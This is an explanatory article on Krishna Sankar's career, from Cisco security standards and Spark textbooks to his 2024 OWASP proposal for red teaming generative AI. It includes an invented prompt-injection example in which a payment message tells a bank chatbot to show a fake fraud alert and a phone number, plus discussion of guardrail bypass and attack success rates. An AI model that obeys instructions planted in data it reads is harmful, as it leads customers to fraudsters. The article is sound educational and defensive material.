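# Krishna Sankar's career, from network security and data science to red teaming generative AI

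## Who is Krishna Sankar, and what did he do before generative AI?

Krishna Sankar is an engineer and author who has worked on computer networks, security, data science and artificial intelligence. He spent the 2000s at Cisco Systems, the American network equipment maker, where he co-wrote a book on wireless network security. He later wrote about Apache Spark, open-source software that spreads data processing over many computers. In June 2024 he and Sandy Dunn, another contributor to the security non-profit OWASP, proposed that OWASP develop a common method for red teaming generative AI. *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation Guidelines Initiative* (Sankar and Dunn, 2024) called the practice "still a black art". OWASP published a guide on the subject seven months after the proposal. Sankar's part in starting that work is the main reason for interest in his career.

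The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes free guidance on software security, written by volunteers. It has published standards for more than two decades, as Sauter notes in *OWASP Red Teaming*, and is best known for its "Top 10" lists of the main risks in a given kind of software. One covers applications that contain a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text that generates text in reply to a prompt. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) also uses the term for models that handle images, audio or plans, because for a tester the similarities matter more than the differences.

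Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, with the owner's permission. In ordinary cybersecurity, a red team tries to get past an organisation's defences. With generative AI, the team also examines the model's output and reports biased answers and confident falsehoods as well as break-ins.

### Security at Cisco

Sankar's interest in security predates both his Spark books and the popularity of language models. He was arguing about security in public fifteen years before his first Spark book came out in 2015.

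Sankar (2000) wrote from a Cisco address in July of that year to a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. He wanted security features in SOAP, a protocol that programs use to exchange messages in XML, a structured text format. His example was BizTalk, a framework for passing business documents between companies, which relied on SOAP. He wrote that he would not trust the draft framework with an open purchase order. A document sent through BizTalk might wait in queues, mail slots and file servers along the way, and the sender could not know which. Encrypting a connection does not protect a document once it is on someone else's server, so the protection has to travel with the message.

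In January 2002 he introduced himself to another W3C group, which was drafting XKMS, a protocol for registering and looking up the public keys that programs use to check signatures and encrypt data. He told its members that he had been working on security "for a few years" and had moved on to the security of XML, and he offered to help with the messaging side (Sankar, 2002).

A more durable standard, the Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML), followed in April. It lets one organisation vouch for a user to another. An authority checks who the user is and issues a short XML statement about how and when it did so. A second site that trusts the authority can then admit the user without another login. *Assertions and Protocol for the OASIS Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML)* (Hallam-Baker and Maler, 2002) credits twenty contributors, including Krishna Sankar of Cisco, but doesn't describe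 what each one did. OASIS, the industry consortium behind SAML, is not connected to the similarly named OWASP. While at Cisco, Sankar also joined an OASIS committee on public-key infrastructure, the system of certificates that ties keys to their owners, but only as an observer.

### *Cisco Wireless LAN Security*

His main security publication from these years is *Cisco Wireless LAN Security*, which he wrote with three Cisco colleagues, Sri Sundaralingam, Darrin Miller and Andrew Balinsky. The book is for people who design, configure and maintain wireless networks in companies. It appeared on 15 November 2004, a little over a decade before his first book on Spark.

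Radio carries beyond the walls of a building, so anyone in range can record a wireless network's traffic. The original protection for 802.11 networks, the family of standards behind Wi-Fi, was a scheme with the name Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), and by 2004 its weaknesses were well known. A WEP device takes a secret key, the same one for everybody on the network, and adds a 24-bit number that is supposed to change with every packet. From the two it generates a stream of pseudo-random bits, the keystream *K*, and combines this with the plain message *P* by the exclusive-or operation to get the encrypted packet:

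*C* = *P* ⊕ *K*, and therefore *K* = *P* ⊕ *C*.

An attacker who knows the plain text of one WEP packet can compute its keystream, which also decrypts every other packet with the same 24-bit number. There are only about 16.8 million such numbers, so a busy network soon reuses them. An attacker can get a matching pair of plain and encrypted text from WEP's own login procedure, in which the access point sends a challenge in plain text and the device returns it encrypted. Other flaws in the way WEP uses its cipher let an eavesdropper who has recorded enough packets work out the secret key itself.

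According to its contents list, *Cisco Wireless LAN Security* (Cisco Press) has a chapter on attacks of this sort, covering recovery of keystreams and keys, reconnaissance, denial of service, attacks on login protocols, and rogue access points, which are unauthorised transmitters plugged into the company's wired network. The chapters after it cover remedies. One is about authentication under 802.1X, where the access point blocks a device's ordinary traffic until a server has checked its credentials. Another explains the encryption in WPA and 802.11i, the successors to WEP, which give each session fresh keys. The rest is mostly about network design. It explains how to connect wireless equipment to the wired network, detect rogue transmitters and give guests access, with example configurations for large enterprises, small offices and public hotspots.

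It is hard to tell how much of this came from Sankar himself. Cisco Press described him as a distinguished engineer, a senior technical rank, with twenty years of experience in software architecture, software development and industrial engineering. His co-authors had closer ties to wireless equipment and to attacks. Sundaralingam worked in Cisco's wireless business unit, Miller was a security researcher, and Balinsky was a security test engineer who had started out at the US Air Force Information Warfare Center. The book and the standards work show that Sankar was a security engineer who worked on protocols and design. The book is weaker evidence that he had ever attacked systems for a living, as a red team does.

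### The move to data

Sankar's interests shifted towards the end of the decade. *Enterprise Web 2.0 Fundamentals* (Sankar and Bouchard, 2009), published that April, introduced managers to blogs, wikis and social networks as business tools, with case studies from inside Cisco. It contains little programming, but one chapter examines how companies such as Twitter, eBay, Amazon and Google built systems that could grow to serve very large numbers of users. Others cover cloud computing and the Semantic Web, a plan to publish web data in a form that programs can interpret. By then, according to Cisco Press, Sankar worked in Cisco's Software Group on large-scale web architectures, social graphs and "intelligent inferences". David Bernstein, a vice-president of that group, called him "a guiding light" in a foreword, though forewords by an author's own managers tend to be generous.

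By about 2010, Sankar had moved to the office of Cisco's chief technology officer to work on cloud computing, according to O'Reilly's biography, *Krishna Sankar*. He also co-chaired the Cloud Incubator at the DMTF, which sets standards for managing computer systems. Around the same time, O'Reilly, the technical publisher, released his video course on building a data service with NoSQL databases, which depart from the traditional table-based design to grow more easily.

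His patents show a similar drift. Patent Leaderboard's *Krishna Sankar*, a page on a site that sorts US patents by inventor, credits him with eleven: five at Cisco, four at the file-storage company Egnyte and two at Volvo Cars. Four of the Cisco patents concern XML, including one for a router that reads the tags in a document and carries out network operations based on them. The total somewhat overstates his output, since the eleven patents have only seven distinct titles. All four Egnyte patents share a title and the same co-inventors, and two of the Cisco patents also share a title.

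Sankar's later biographies leave out his job at Egnyte. In an undated blog post, *A View From Egnyte Engineering*, he discussed the search for suitable hardware for "our cloud object store" and linked to slides from a tutorial he had given at the 2010 OSCON conference, so he must have joined in 2010 or later. The four patents are for this kind of system, which stores files as separate objects for cloud services. The Patent Office granted the earliest in 2015, but a grant can come years after the original application, so it does not establish when he held the job.

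Several short biographies from publishers and conferences cover what came next. They agree closely, but none dates the earlier jobs. They work back from his current job to Cisco, which suggests that he was director of data science at an unnamed bioinformatics startup and then principal architect and data scientist at Tata America International, part of India's Tata group. By 2015 he was chief data scientist at BlackArrow, a television-advertising technology company, according to PyData's *Krishna Sankar*, his speaker page for that year's conference on data analysis. All of this, including Egnyte, has to fit into about five years.

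The biographies differ on two minor points. Packt, which published his Spark books, described him in 2015 as director *of* "a data science and bioinformatics start-up", which implies that he ran the company. PyData gave the narrower title in 2015 and 2016, as did the biography in his next Spark book, so Packt's wording is probably an editing mistake. O'Reilly's *About the Author*, the online copy of that later biography, gives Cadent Technology's web address instead of BlackArrow's. The job title and its place in the sequence are the same, which suggests that he held one post and the company changed its name.

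By October 2016, when Packt published *Fast Data Processing with Spark 2* (Sankar, 2016), Sankar had become a senior specialist and AI data scientist at Volvo Cars, working on autonomous vehicles. PyData described his job in much the same way that year. His two Volvo patents, granted in August 2022 and March 2023, are more about running transport services than driving. One covers forecasting demand for vehicles in a given area from the preferences of groups of users. The other covers using game theory and neural networks to coordinate services that several parties provide.

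By this time, his public profile no longer included security. A reader of his 2015 and 2016 biographies would reasonably have thought of him as a data scientist. They mention talks on Spark, machine learning, social-media analysis and predicting American football results, as well as guest lectures at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey.

### U.S. Bank

His next dated post is from eight years later, when DeveloperWeek (2025), a conference for software developers, listed him as senior vice-president and distinguished engineer at U.S. Bank, responsible for "Generative AI Red Teaming, Guardrails & Explainability". Guardrails are filters or rules around a model that block or change unwanted inputs and outputs, and explainability is the effort to show why a model gave the answer it did. He was due to give a 25-minute online talk in the conference's security track on 20 February 2025, and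 the schedule lists "OWASP Certified" under his name.

It is unknown when he left Volvo or what year he joined the bank, so it is unclear whether he was already testing generative AI at work when he and Dunn wrote their proposal in June 2024. A conference listing for February 2025 does not establish where he works at the end of 2026. He was at Cisco by July 2000 and was still there around 2010, but the biographies don't give his first or last year there.

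### Is this one person?

A shared name and employer are weak evidence that two sources describe the same person. Krishna and Sankar are both common Indian names, and Cisco had more than 65,000 employees in 2009, according to a foreword to Sankar and Bouchard's book.

The Cisco author and the Spark author are nonetheless almost certainly the same man, because their biographies share both a rank at Cisco and a hobby of judging Lego robotics. On its page from about 2010, O'Reilly credited a Cisco distinguished engineer with both the wireless book and the Web 2.0 book, and added that he served as a technical judge at Lego robotics competitions, up to world level. Packt's biography of the Spark author lists the same rank at Cisco and a post as robots design judge at the Lego world competition in St. Louis.

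The evidence connecting the Spark author to OWASP is an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the 2024 proposal, one of the two authors writes "I have a GitHub repository" of papers and benchmarks on AI red teaming, and gives an address under the account name xsankar. The same account holds the code for Sankar's 2016 Spark book, according to the repository's own page, *fdps-v3*. Packt's *Spark 2.0 Concepts*, a chapter of the book, also gives that address for the notebooks and datasets. Nothing suggests that the account has changed hands.

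Two other identifications are very probably correct, but they rest on matching details, with no link as direct as the GitHub account. The speaker from U.S. Bank has the same name and specialism, his listing mentions OWASP, and his biography covers AI, data science, security and networks, an unusual combination that matches the career above. The Krishna Sankar who wrote to the standards lists in 2000 and 2002 worked at Cisco on XML and security, which are also the subjects of the Cisco patents and close to that of the 2004 book.

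## Which Spark books did he write, and what do they teach?

Sankar's two Spark books are the second and third editions of a textbook that Holden Karau, a software engineer, first wrote alone. Karau's *Fast Data Processing with Spark* (2013), which Packt published in October, explains how to install Spark, try it out interactively and write programs for it in Java, Scala and Python. Sankar joined for the 184-page second edition, which came out on 31 March (Sankar and Karau, 2015).

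Catalogues differ on who wrote the third edition, *Fast Data Processing with Spark 2*, a 274-page paperback from October 2016. O'Reilly and the German bookseller Schweitzer list Sankar alone. Packt's product page lists Sankar and Karau, while another page on its site for the same edition lists only Karau. The book itself is the best evidence. Its credits page names Sankar as the sole author, and the only author biography in it is his.

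Karau's name may have stayed on some listings by mistake, or Packt may have been crediting her for text that survived. The copyright page presents the three editions as one book, first published in 2013, and the first six chapters of the third edition follow the order of the second, from installation to handling data. Some of her material probably survived, but it is unclear how much. There is no fourth edition. A 2025 e-book from Packt has the third edition's 2016 copyright date, twelve chapters and 274 pages.

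### How Spark works

Spark is for jobs that would take a single computer too long. In the third edition, Sankar wrote, "If our monthly runs take 40 days, we have a problem." He taught data parallelism as the solution, which means splitting a dataset into parts and running the same steps on all of them at once. The programmer writes a driver program. A cluster manager starts processes called executors on other machines, and these carry out the work in small tasks.

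Spark's basic data structure is the resilient distributed dataset (RDD). Apache Spark's *RDD Programming Guide* defines it as a fault-tolerant collection of elements that a program can process in parallel. Spark divides an RDD into partitions, spreads them across machines and runs one task for each partition. Hadoop, an older framework for processing large datasets, normally stores files in 128 MB blocks. Spark makes one partition from each block by default, so a 1,280 MB file becomes ten partitions.

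In his slides *Introduction to Apache Spark*, Patrick Wendell of Databricks divides RDD operations into transformations and actions. A transformation, such as filtering out elements, makes a new RDD from an old one. An action, such as counting the elements, produces a result or saves the data. linuxism's *RDD Operations*, a blog copy of part of the Spark guide, calls transformations "lazy" because Spark records them but doesn't compute them until the program calls an action.

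These notes also make an RDD resilient. If a machine fails, Spark can repeat the noted steps to rebuild the lost partitions.

An RDD can be in memory or on disk, and a programmer can tell Spark to keep it in memory. This saves a lot of time when a program uses the same data repeatedly, as many machine-learning algorithms do while adjusting a model. Hadoop's own processing system, MapReduce, writes results to disk after each job and has to read them back for the next one.

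### The same query in two forms

This example uses invented numbers. A company has made nine sales in three regions, Spark has split the sales records across three partitions, and the company wants the total for each region.

| Partition | Sales | Subtotals within the partition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | North 40, South 25, North 10 | North 50, South 25 |
| 2 | South 30, West 20, North 15 | North 15, South 30, West 20 |
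| 3 | West 35, South 5, West 15 | South 5, West 50 |

With an RDD, the program in Python could be:

```
sales.map(lambda s: (s.region, s.amount)) \
     .reduceByKey(lambda a, b: a + b) \
     .collect()
```

The first line turns each sale into a pair, such as (North, 40). The second adds up the amounts for each region. Both are transformations, so Spark does no work until it reaches `collect()`, the action that returns the answer to the driver program.

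Spark then adds up the sales inside each partition, which gives the seven subtotals in the right-hand column. It sends them over the network so that all the subtotals for a region end up together, and adds them:

- North: 50 + 15 = 65
- South: 25 + 30 + 5 = 60
- West: 20 + 50 = 70

The three totals add up to 195, as do the nine sales. Sending seven subtotals instead of nine sales saves little, but if each partition held a million sales, Spark would still send at most nine subtotals.

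A DataFrame is also spread over many machines, but its data is in named columns. Apache Spark's *SparkR (R on Spark)* compares it to a table in a relational database, "with richer optimizations under the hood". With a DataFrame, the program is one line:

```
sales.groupBy("region").sum("amount").show()
```

Both versions produce the same totals, but the DataFrame version gives Spark more choice in how to compute them. In the RDD version, the programmer supplies small functions (the parts that begin with `lambda`). Spark generally can't determine which fields these functions use or what they do with them, so it has to run them as written on each sale's full record. The DataFrame version specifies only the columns and the operation, and a part of Spark called Catalyst looks for an efficient way to carry it out. Catalyst has its own chapter in the guidebook *Mastering Apache Spark 2.x* on the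 reading site QQ阅读.

Suppose each sale has five columns: date, customer, product, region and amount. The file is in Parquet, a format that stores each column separately. The nine sales contain 45 values, but the query uses only the region and the amount, so Spark can read 18 values and skip the rest.

Suppose the company wants totals for only North and South, and the programmer filters out West after adding up the sales. Catalyst can move the filter to the start, because leaving out West's sales does not affect the other two totals. Three of the nine sales drop out immediately, and Spark sends five subtotals instead of seven. In the RDD version, Spark would add up West's sales and then discard the total, unless the programmer had put the filter first.

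### From the second edition to the third

Much of the difference between Sankar's two editions comes from Spark's own shift from RDDs to DataFrames. The contents lists of Sankar and Karau and of the third edition compare as follows:

| Subject | Second edition, 2015 | Third edition, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | One chapter | One chapter, for Spark 2.0.0 |
| Interactive shell | Loading files, and a first statistical model | Loading files, and using the shell in Python |
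| Spark SQL | One chapter | One chapter, plus another on DataFrames |
| Machine learning | One chapter, on the MLlib library | One chapter, on "ML pipelines" |
| R | No chapter | No chapter |
| Graph processing | No chapter | One chapter |
| Testing programs | One chapter | No chapter |

The third edition is for data scientists and engineers who are new to Spark. According to its preface, they need only basic programming skills and an ordinary computer. In the installation chapter, Sankar describes installing Spark himself. Compiling it took about 28 minutes on his Mac and 38 on a small machine rented from Amazon, where he first had to install the Java compiler. To check that Spark works, he had readers run a sample program that estimates pi from random points. His own run took about a second and gave 3.14216, which is right to two decimal places. The same command works on one machine or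 many, so a beginner can learn on a laptop before paying for a cluster.

The next step is the shell, where the user types a command and sees the result at once. Sankar recommended it for trying out short pieces of code. Spark SQL, which he thought was probably Spark's most widely used feature, accepts queries in SQL, the standard database language. The chapter on DataFrames then uses a set of sales records to add up the value of each order and group the orders by date, much as in the example above but with more steps.

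Sankar called the machine-learning chapter his favourite, and the one to take to a remote island. It covers predicting a number, sorting items into classes, finding groups in data and recommending products. For most of these, the reader loads the data, turns it into features a model can use, splits it, makes predictions and evaluates them. Splitting the data keeps some of it unseen by the model for a fair test, because a model can do well on the examples it learned from and badly on new ones.

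According to its sales description, the third edition teaches readers to use R, a programming language for statistics, with Spark. But Sankar's detailed contents list has no chapter or section on R, so anyone who bought the book for that was probably disappointed.

A new chapter covers graphs, which are networks of points and links, such as people who follow each other online. Readers start with a small graph, find each person's oldest follower, and finish with a case study of tweets about AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

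Sankar made room partly by dropping two chapters, one on testing Spark programs and one on tips and tricks. The tips chapter included "A quick note on security", the only heading about security in either edition.

### What has dated

The third edition describes Spark 2.0.0, which came out in July 2016. Sankar noted that new versions were appearing every 90 days, so parts of the book were bound to age quickly. Spark has since reached version 4.2.0. Apache Spark's *Spark Release 4.2.0* reports work on more than 1,700 tickets, including new types for geographical data and a way to read only changed rows.

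The installation chapter is the most outdated. In it, Sankar tells readers to use Java 7 or later, but Spark stopped supporting Java 7 in version 2.2.0. He also explains how to run Spark under a cluster manager called Mesos. The current Apache Spark guide mentions only Spark's own manager and Hadoop's YARN where it describes how a program chooses its cluster. Even in 2016, the scripts for setting up Spark on Amazon's servers had just moved, so Sankar sent readers to the release notes to find them.

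The machine-learning chapter in the second edition is more dated than the one in the third. MLlib has an older interface based on RDDs and a newer one based on DataFrames and pipelines. According to course slides from San Diego State University, the RDD interface is in "maintenance mode", which normally means that developers fix bugs but add no features. The second edition almost certainly teaches the RDD interface, because the newer one was still experimental in early 2015. The third teaches pipelines, which remain the recommended approach.

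The missing R chapter would have dated too. Spark's developers deprecated SparkR, the official R package, in version 4.0.0, and they still warn in the 4.1.2 documentation that a future version will remove it. The explanations of RDDs, partitions and the driver program in Sankar's book have lasted much better. A beginner could still learn from them, and the current guide describes these concepts in nearly the same terms.

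### Talks and tutorials

Demand for this kind of teaching was high when the second edition came out. Databricks, which sells a cloud service based on Spark, held a conference in New York on 18 March 2015 and taught more than 500 people in three parallel classes the next day, according to its *A look back at Spark Summit East* (2015). In his own biographies, Sankar mentions a Spark Summit talk and machine-learning tutorials at the 2016 Strata conferences in San Jose and London.

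At PyData Seattle in 2015, Sankar gave a 40-minute talk for novices, *Big Data Analytics*, about how organisations waste their data. He set out to explain "anti-patterns", common practices that look sensible but work badly, and their "antidotes". One anti-pattern was the "data swamp", which usually means a store holding so much unsorted data that nobody can find or trust anything in it. Another was the "Technology Stampede", presumably a rush to buy tools before deciding what they are for. The abstract starts from a pipeline that runs from collecting data through modelling to prediction and recommendation. Sankar used a similar pipeline in the preface to the third edition to argue for Spark. He wrote that data management, modelling and deployment had been separate, and that Spark could join them and build models on larger datasets instead of samples.

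The following year he taught a more practical class. PyData's *Conference Schedule* (2016) lists his 90-minute tutorial on the morning of 12 August, two months before the third edition. It covered pandas, a Python library that also arranges data in tables with named columns, but on a single computer. The outline of Sankar's *Pandas, Data Wrangling & Data Science* starts with the passenger list of the Titanic, then moves on to data wrangling (cleaning, combining and reshaping data before analysis) with sales records, State of the Union speeches and data from a 2015 recommendation contest.

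The third edition also includes the passenger list and the speeches, and it appears to include the same sales records. A student could therefore learn on a laptop with pandas and repeat much the same exercises in Spark. PyVideo, a catalogue of recorded Python talks, lists both PyData sessions and a third on preparing data for Kaggle, which runs data-science competitions.

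## What did he propose to OWASP about testing generative AI?

Sankar and Sandy Dunn wanted OWASP to put together a common method for red teaming generative AI and a set of standard tests. They wrote three drafts of the proposal, dated 7, 10 and 14 June 2024. They narrowed the focus in the second draft after comments from three readers, and added detail in the third, mostly in response to John Sotiropoulos, who was responsible for aligning the OWASP project with other standards.

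The document presents the views of both Sankar and Dunn. Sankar probably wrote most of the main text, which refers to him as "I" and to Dunn as "Sandy". Dunn wrote the call for volunteers at the end, which includes the line "We're not AI doomers only talking about the problems". Doomers are people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. The main text praises her call, but the line is poor evidence of what Sankar thinks about such risks. The public version of the call, OWASP's *Red Teaming* (2024), published that September, does not contain the word "doomers".

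OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications lists the main risks for developers. Sankar and Dunn wanted to add the "how", because the tests, the interpretation of results and the remedies were "neither well defined nor standardized". They built on an exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, where attendees attacked language models from several companies. The White House (2023) concluded from the event that outside testers could find bias, discrimination and privacy problems as well as security flaws. Sankar and Dunn took from the exercise the idea that a red team tests a model's safeguards as well as the model, and so shows which guardrails work.

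They planned a short guide for security chiefs, checklists for regulators and executives, best practices for security engineers, and datasets and tools for developers. One commenter warned about scope creep, which was a reasonable concern because volunteers would have to write all of it.

The proposal links to two of Sankar's collections on GitHub as a starting point for the tests. He described one, AI-Red-Teaming, as in "very initial stages". The other, Awesome-LLM-Eval-MetricMinds, appears from its name to be about evaluating language models. The red-teaming collection seems to have attracted little notice. An undated snapshot from a software index, Ecosyste.ms' *AI-Red-Teaming*, shows three stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks, and one copy, which another user made about eight months after Sankar created the collection.

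### Four differences from traditional red teaming

Sankar and Dunn thought that red teaming generative AI differs from the traditional kind in its inputs, goals, remedies and dependence on context.

Ordinary software usually accepts a limited range of inputs, such as a date in a date field, but a language model accepts any text, so testers can't try every input. Sankar and Dunn concluded that testers have to examine the system's knowledge. Testers would ask it questions and compare the answers with a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things, such as a savings account and its interest rate. They would also check implicatures, which are things an answer suggests without stating. For example, "There is no fee in the first year" suggests that there is one in the second.

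The proposal is less reliable on traditional red teaming, which it describes as testing systems with random inputs. That is closer to fuzzing, which looks for bugs by feeding a program malformed data. The notes at the end describe red teaming better. Red teams try to stay hidden and may trick staff or enter buildings to see whether the organisation notices, while penetration testers look for as many flaws as they can within an agreed scope. The proposal's point about inputs is therefore a sound contrast between language models and ordinary software, but not between two kinds of red team.

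A chatbot can harm people without anyone breaking into it, so Sankar and Dunn widened the goals to include protecting users from biased or toxic output and keeping users' trust, which false or irrelevant answers undermine.

The range of remedies is wider too. A traditional red team recommends stronger defences. After an AI red team's report, engineers may also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) or improve the documents it receives. The report is therefore for machine-learning engineers as well as security staff.

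Sankar and Dunn also rejected using one guardrail for every system, because the same behaviour can be a fault in one application and useful in another.

### Three dimensions, and a bank's chatbot

The proposal then divides the work into three dimensions:

| Dimension | Risk | Main concern | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompts and data | Protecting the operator | Adversarial attacks and vulnerability scanning |
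| Safety | Harmful interactions, such as bias, toxicity and misinformation | Protecting users | Evaluations |
| Trust | Unreliable knowledge | Giving users justified confidence | Evaluations |

Security here has its usual meaning of keeping data confidential, unaltered and available.

The following example and its figures are invented and do not come from the proposal. A bank's chatbot answers customers' questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it finds passages in the bank's documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The chatbot can also look up a customer's recent payments.

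To test security, the red team tries a prompt injection, which is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A tester sends one penny to a customer's account with a message telling the chatbot to report a fraud alert and give out a certain phone number. When the customer asks for a summary of recent payments, the chatbot reads the message too. If it passes on the number as the bank's advice, the attack has worked. The bank can add a guardrail that blocks any phone number not on its list, and the red team then looks for a way around it.

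To test safety, evaluators write 500 questions as if from customers who are short of money and send each one twice, changing only the customer's name. The chatbot suggests a free repayment plan to 60% of customers with one group of names and 45% with the other. It treats customers unequally even though nobody has attacked the system. The bank fine-tunes the model and runs the same questions again.

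Testing trust requires questions with known answers. The evaluators ask 100 about fees, and the chatbot gets eight wrong. To find out why, they can use the proposal's "RAG/LLM Alignment triad". The RAG triad usually means three checks: whether the retrieved passages are relevant, whether they support the answer, and whether the answer addresses the question. In six of the eight cases, the system retrieved last year's price list. In the other two, it retrieved the right list but the model misread it. Better retrieval would fix those six errors, which testing the model alone would not have found.

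Such errors can cost money. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares.

A chatbot could get a perfect score on the bank's 100 questions and still have an error rate of 3%, which means 30,000 wrong answers for every million questions. At that rate, it would answer 100 independent questions without a mistake about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derived a general limit of this kind. A fairly small benchmark can give good evidence that a common harm is absent, but no benchmark of feasible size can do so for a sufficiently rare one. Kaur checked eight sets of evaluations and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

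### Is hallucination always a fault?

Sankar and Dunn's main example of why context matters was hallucination, in which a model presents false or unsupported output as fact. They considered it bad for "deterministic apps", where a question has one right answer, but "an essential component" of creative ones, such as drug discovery, protein folding, marketing and recommendation. In support, they cited two articles by shortened links, one of which ends in "hallucination-is-a-feature". Sankar may have written the articles, but the proposal gives no titles or authors to confirm this.

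Others had already expressed the idea. In December 2023, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that "hallucination is all LLMs do" (Willison, 2023). A model generates true and false text in the same way, and people call the result a hallucination only when it is false. Two months before the proposal, Fortune (2024) quoted the technology executive Raza Habib, who wanted models to act as "conjecture machines" that suggest strange ideas for people to filter.

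The view has some experimental support. In *Hallucinations Improve LLMs in Drug Discovery*, researchers asked language models to predict the properties of molecules. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored 18.35% higher with hallucinated text in its prompt than without it. The score measures how well a model ranks molecules that have a property above those that lack it. But these questions had right answers, so the experiment shows that false text can help a model reach true conclusions, not that a false conclusion is useful.

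James Collins, a professor at MIT, gave an example closer to what Sankar and Dunn meant. According to *Hallucinatory AI May Not Necessarily Be a Bad Thing*, he asks models for new molecules in his search for antibiotics. Scientists can test the suggested molecules before anyone relies on them, but a bank customer who gets the wrong fee from a chatbot will probably believe it.

Sankar and Dunn use "hallucination" loosely. A new molecule is not a false statement if a chemist asked for a suggestion. Protein folding is also an odd example, because predicting an existing protein's shape has a right answer, whereas designing a new protein is creative. Even in marketing, a bank wants an original slogan but not an invented interest rate. Sankar and Dunn were right that testers need to decide what counts as a failure in each application, but testers will often have to decide this for each kind of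 statement within it.

### Sotiropoulos's objections

In a comment on the second version, Sotiropoulos said that vulnerability scanning and evaluation are different. Fine-tuning or better retrieval may improve a model's answers, but new vulnerabilities will appear regardless. Sankar and Dunn agreed, and the third version has attacks as a separate dimension.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a later paper by Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), supports him, pointing out that many well-known flaws in AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, such as images with small changes that make a model misidentify them, for over a decade with little progress. Ordinary computing has a few flaws like this, including Spectre, which affects modern processors. Engineers patch the attacks they know about and add layers of defence to make new ones harder to carry out. The bank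 would likewise be wise to assume that some prompt injections will succeed and limit what its chatbot can do.

The methods differ as well. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts benchmarks, which use fixed inputs, with red teaming, which is "dynamic and adversarial". A red team can change its approach after each reply, so it is better at finding unexpected failures. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a risk is not necessarily low just because a red team did not find it.

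Sankar and Dunn still wanted the two activities to support each other. Red teams would start from existing evaluations, such as those in Inspect, the UK AI Safety Institute's testing software, and their findings would lead to new evaluations. For example, the bank could run the one-penny attack before every release to check whether the old weakness had returned, although a fraudster would probably try different wording.

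Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argued in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people often compare rates that measure different things. Suppose two teams run the same attacks on the bank's chatbot, and each attack has a 1% chance of working on any one try. A team that tries each attack once will report a rate of about 1%. A team that tries each one 50 times, and counts it as successful if any try works, will report 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

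Sotiropoulos also objected to mapping the Top 10 to other frameworks, which Sankar and Dunn proposed as a later goal. These frameworks included the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Sankar and Dunn also wanted to include companies' own policies on responsible AI, so that security staff could see everything together. Sotiropoulos replied that few people use mappings apart from those "compiling compliance documentation or vendor reports". He thought people needed a guide to how the standards fit together, and he was already drafting one. The third version includes both the goal and his objection.

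He was right as far as testers are concerned. A table can show them that prompt injection is in both the Top 10 and ATLAS, but not how to test for it. Mapping is more useful to a bank's compliance staff, who may need to show that one test meets several requirements. OWASP's public call in September did not list mapping among the project's goals.

### What counts as AI red teaming?

Sankar and Dunn wrote that NIST had coined the term "AI Red Teaming". This is very probably wrong, because AI companies were already using "red teaming" for such work by 2022. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, discusses exercises at DeepMind and Anthropic and cites papers from 2021 and 2022, including two from 2022 with "Red Teaming Language Models" in their titles. The mistake may have come from an October 2023 US presidential order that defined "AI red-teaming" and told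 the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, to help write guidelines for it.

Feffer and colleagues considered the order's definition too vague. It covers structured testing for flaws in an AI system, but does not specify which flaws matter, who should look for them or what should happen next. They compared six exercises and found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria for success. Some testers with little time kept returning to subjects where they could easily get harmful output. The organisers published examples of what they had found in only half of the cases. The researchers concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater".

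Others have disagreed about how much the term "red teaming" should cover. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued after the DEF CON event that attacking a model through prompts is more like stress testing than traditional red teaming. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), by Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues at the bank Capital One, defines red teaming as proactively attacking language models to find their vulnerabilities. That definition would cover an attempt to provoke toxic answers but not a routine check of answers about fees.

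Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to be a branch of cybersecurity red teaming, because attackers will use whichever part of a system is weakest. In the research they discuss, no cybersecurity red team had exploited an AI component, and no AI red team had reported scanning the surrounding software. This is a good argument for combining the teams and is compatible with the security dimension of Sankar's proposal, but it is a weaker argument for treating biased advice as a cybersecurity problem. For social harms, they recommend consulting psychologists or sociologists.

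In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue instead for a broader practice in which red teams challenge assumptions, starting before anyone builds the system. Their red team would ask whether the bank needs a chatbot at all, when it could give customers a clear price list. Sankar and Dunn's three dimensions don't cover that question because they apply to a system that already exists.

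The proposal uses "red teaming" more broadly than many security specialists would, which adds to the confusion. But its three dimensions apply whatever the tests are called. For example, the bank could call the attacks "red teaming" and the other tests "evaluation" and still run them all.

Sankar and Dunn's definition of AI red teaming as the work of "human testers" has dated. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated. They then had an AI model carry out 22,500 attacks under 45 sets of instructions, and found that features of the instructions helped predict how often the attacks succeeded. A standard method therefore needs to cover the instructions given to testers, whether human or AI. Sankar and Dunn planned standard prompts, datasets and metrics, but did not mention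 instructions in their proposal.

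## What became of the proposal, and who leads the work now?

OWASP took up the proposal within three months. On 12 September 2024 it called for volunteers and named Sankar and Dunn as team leads. The group held its first call on 18 September and planned to meet every two weeks.

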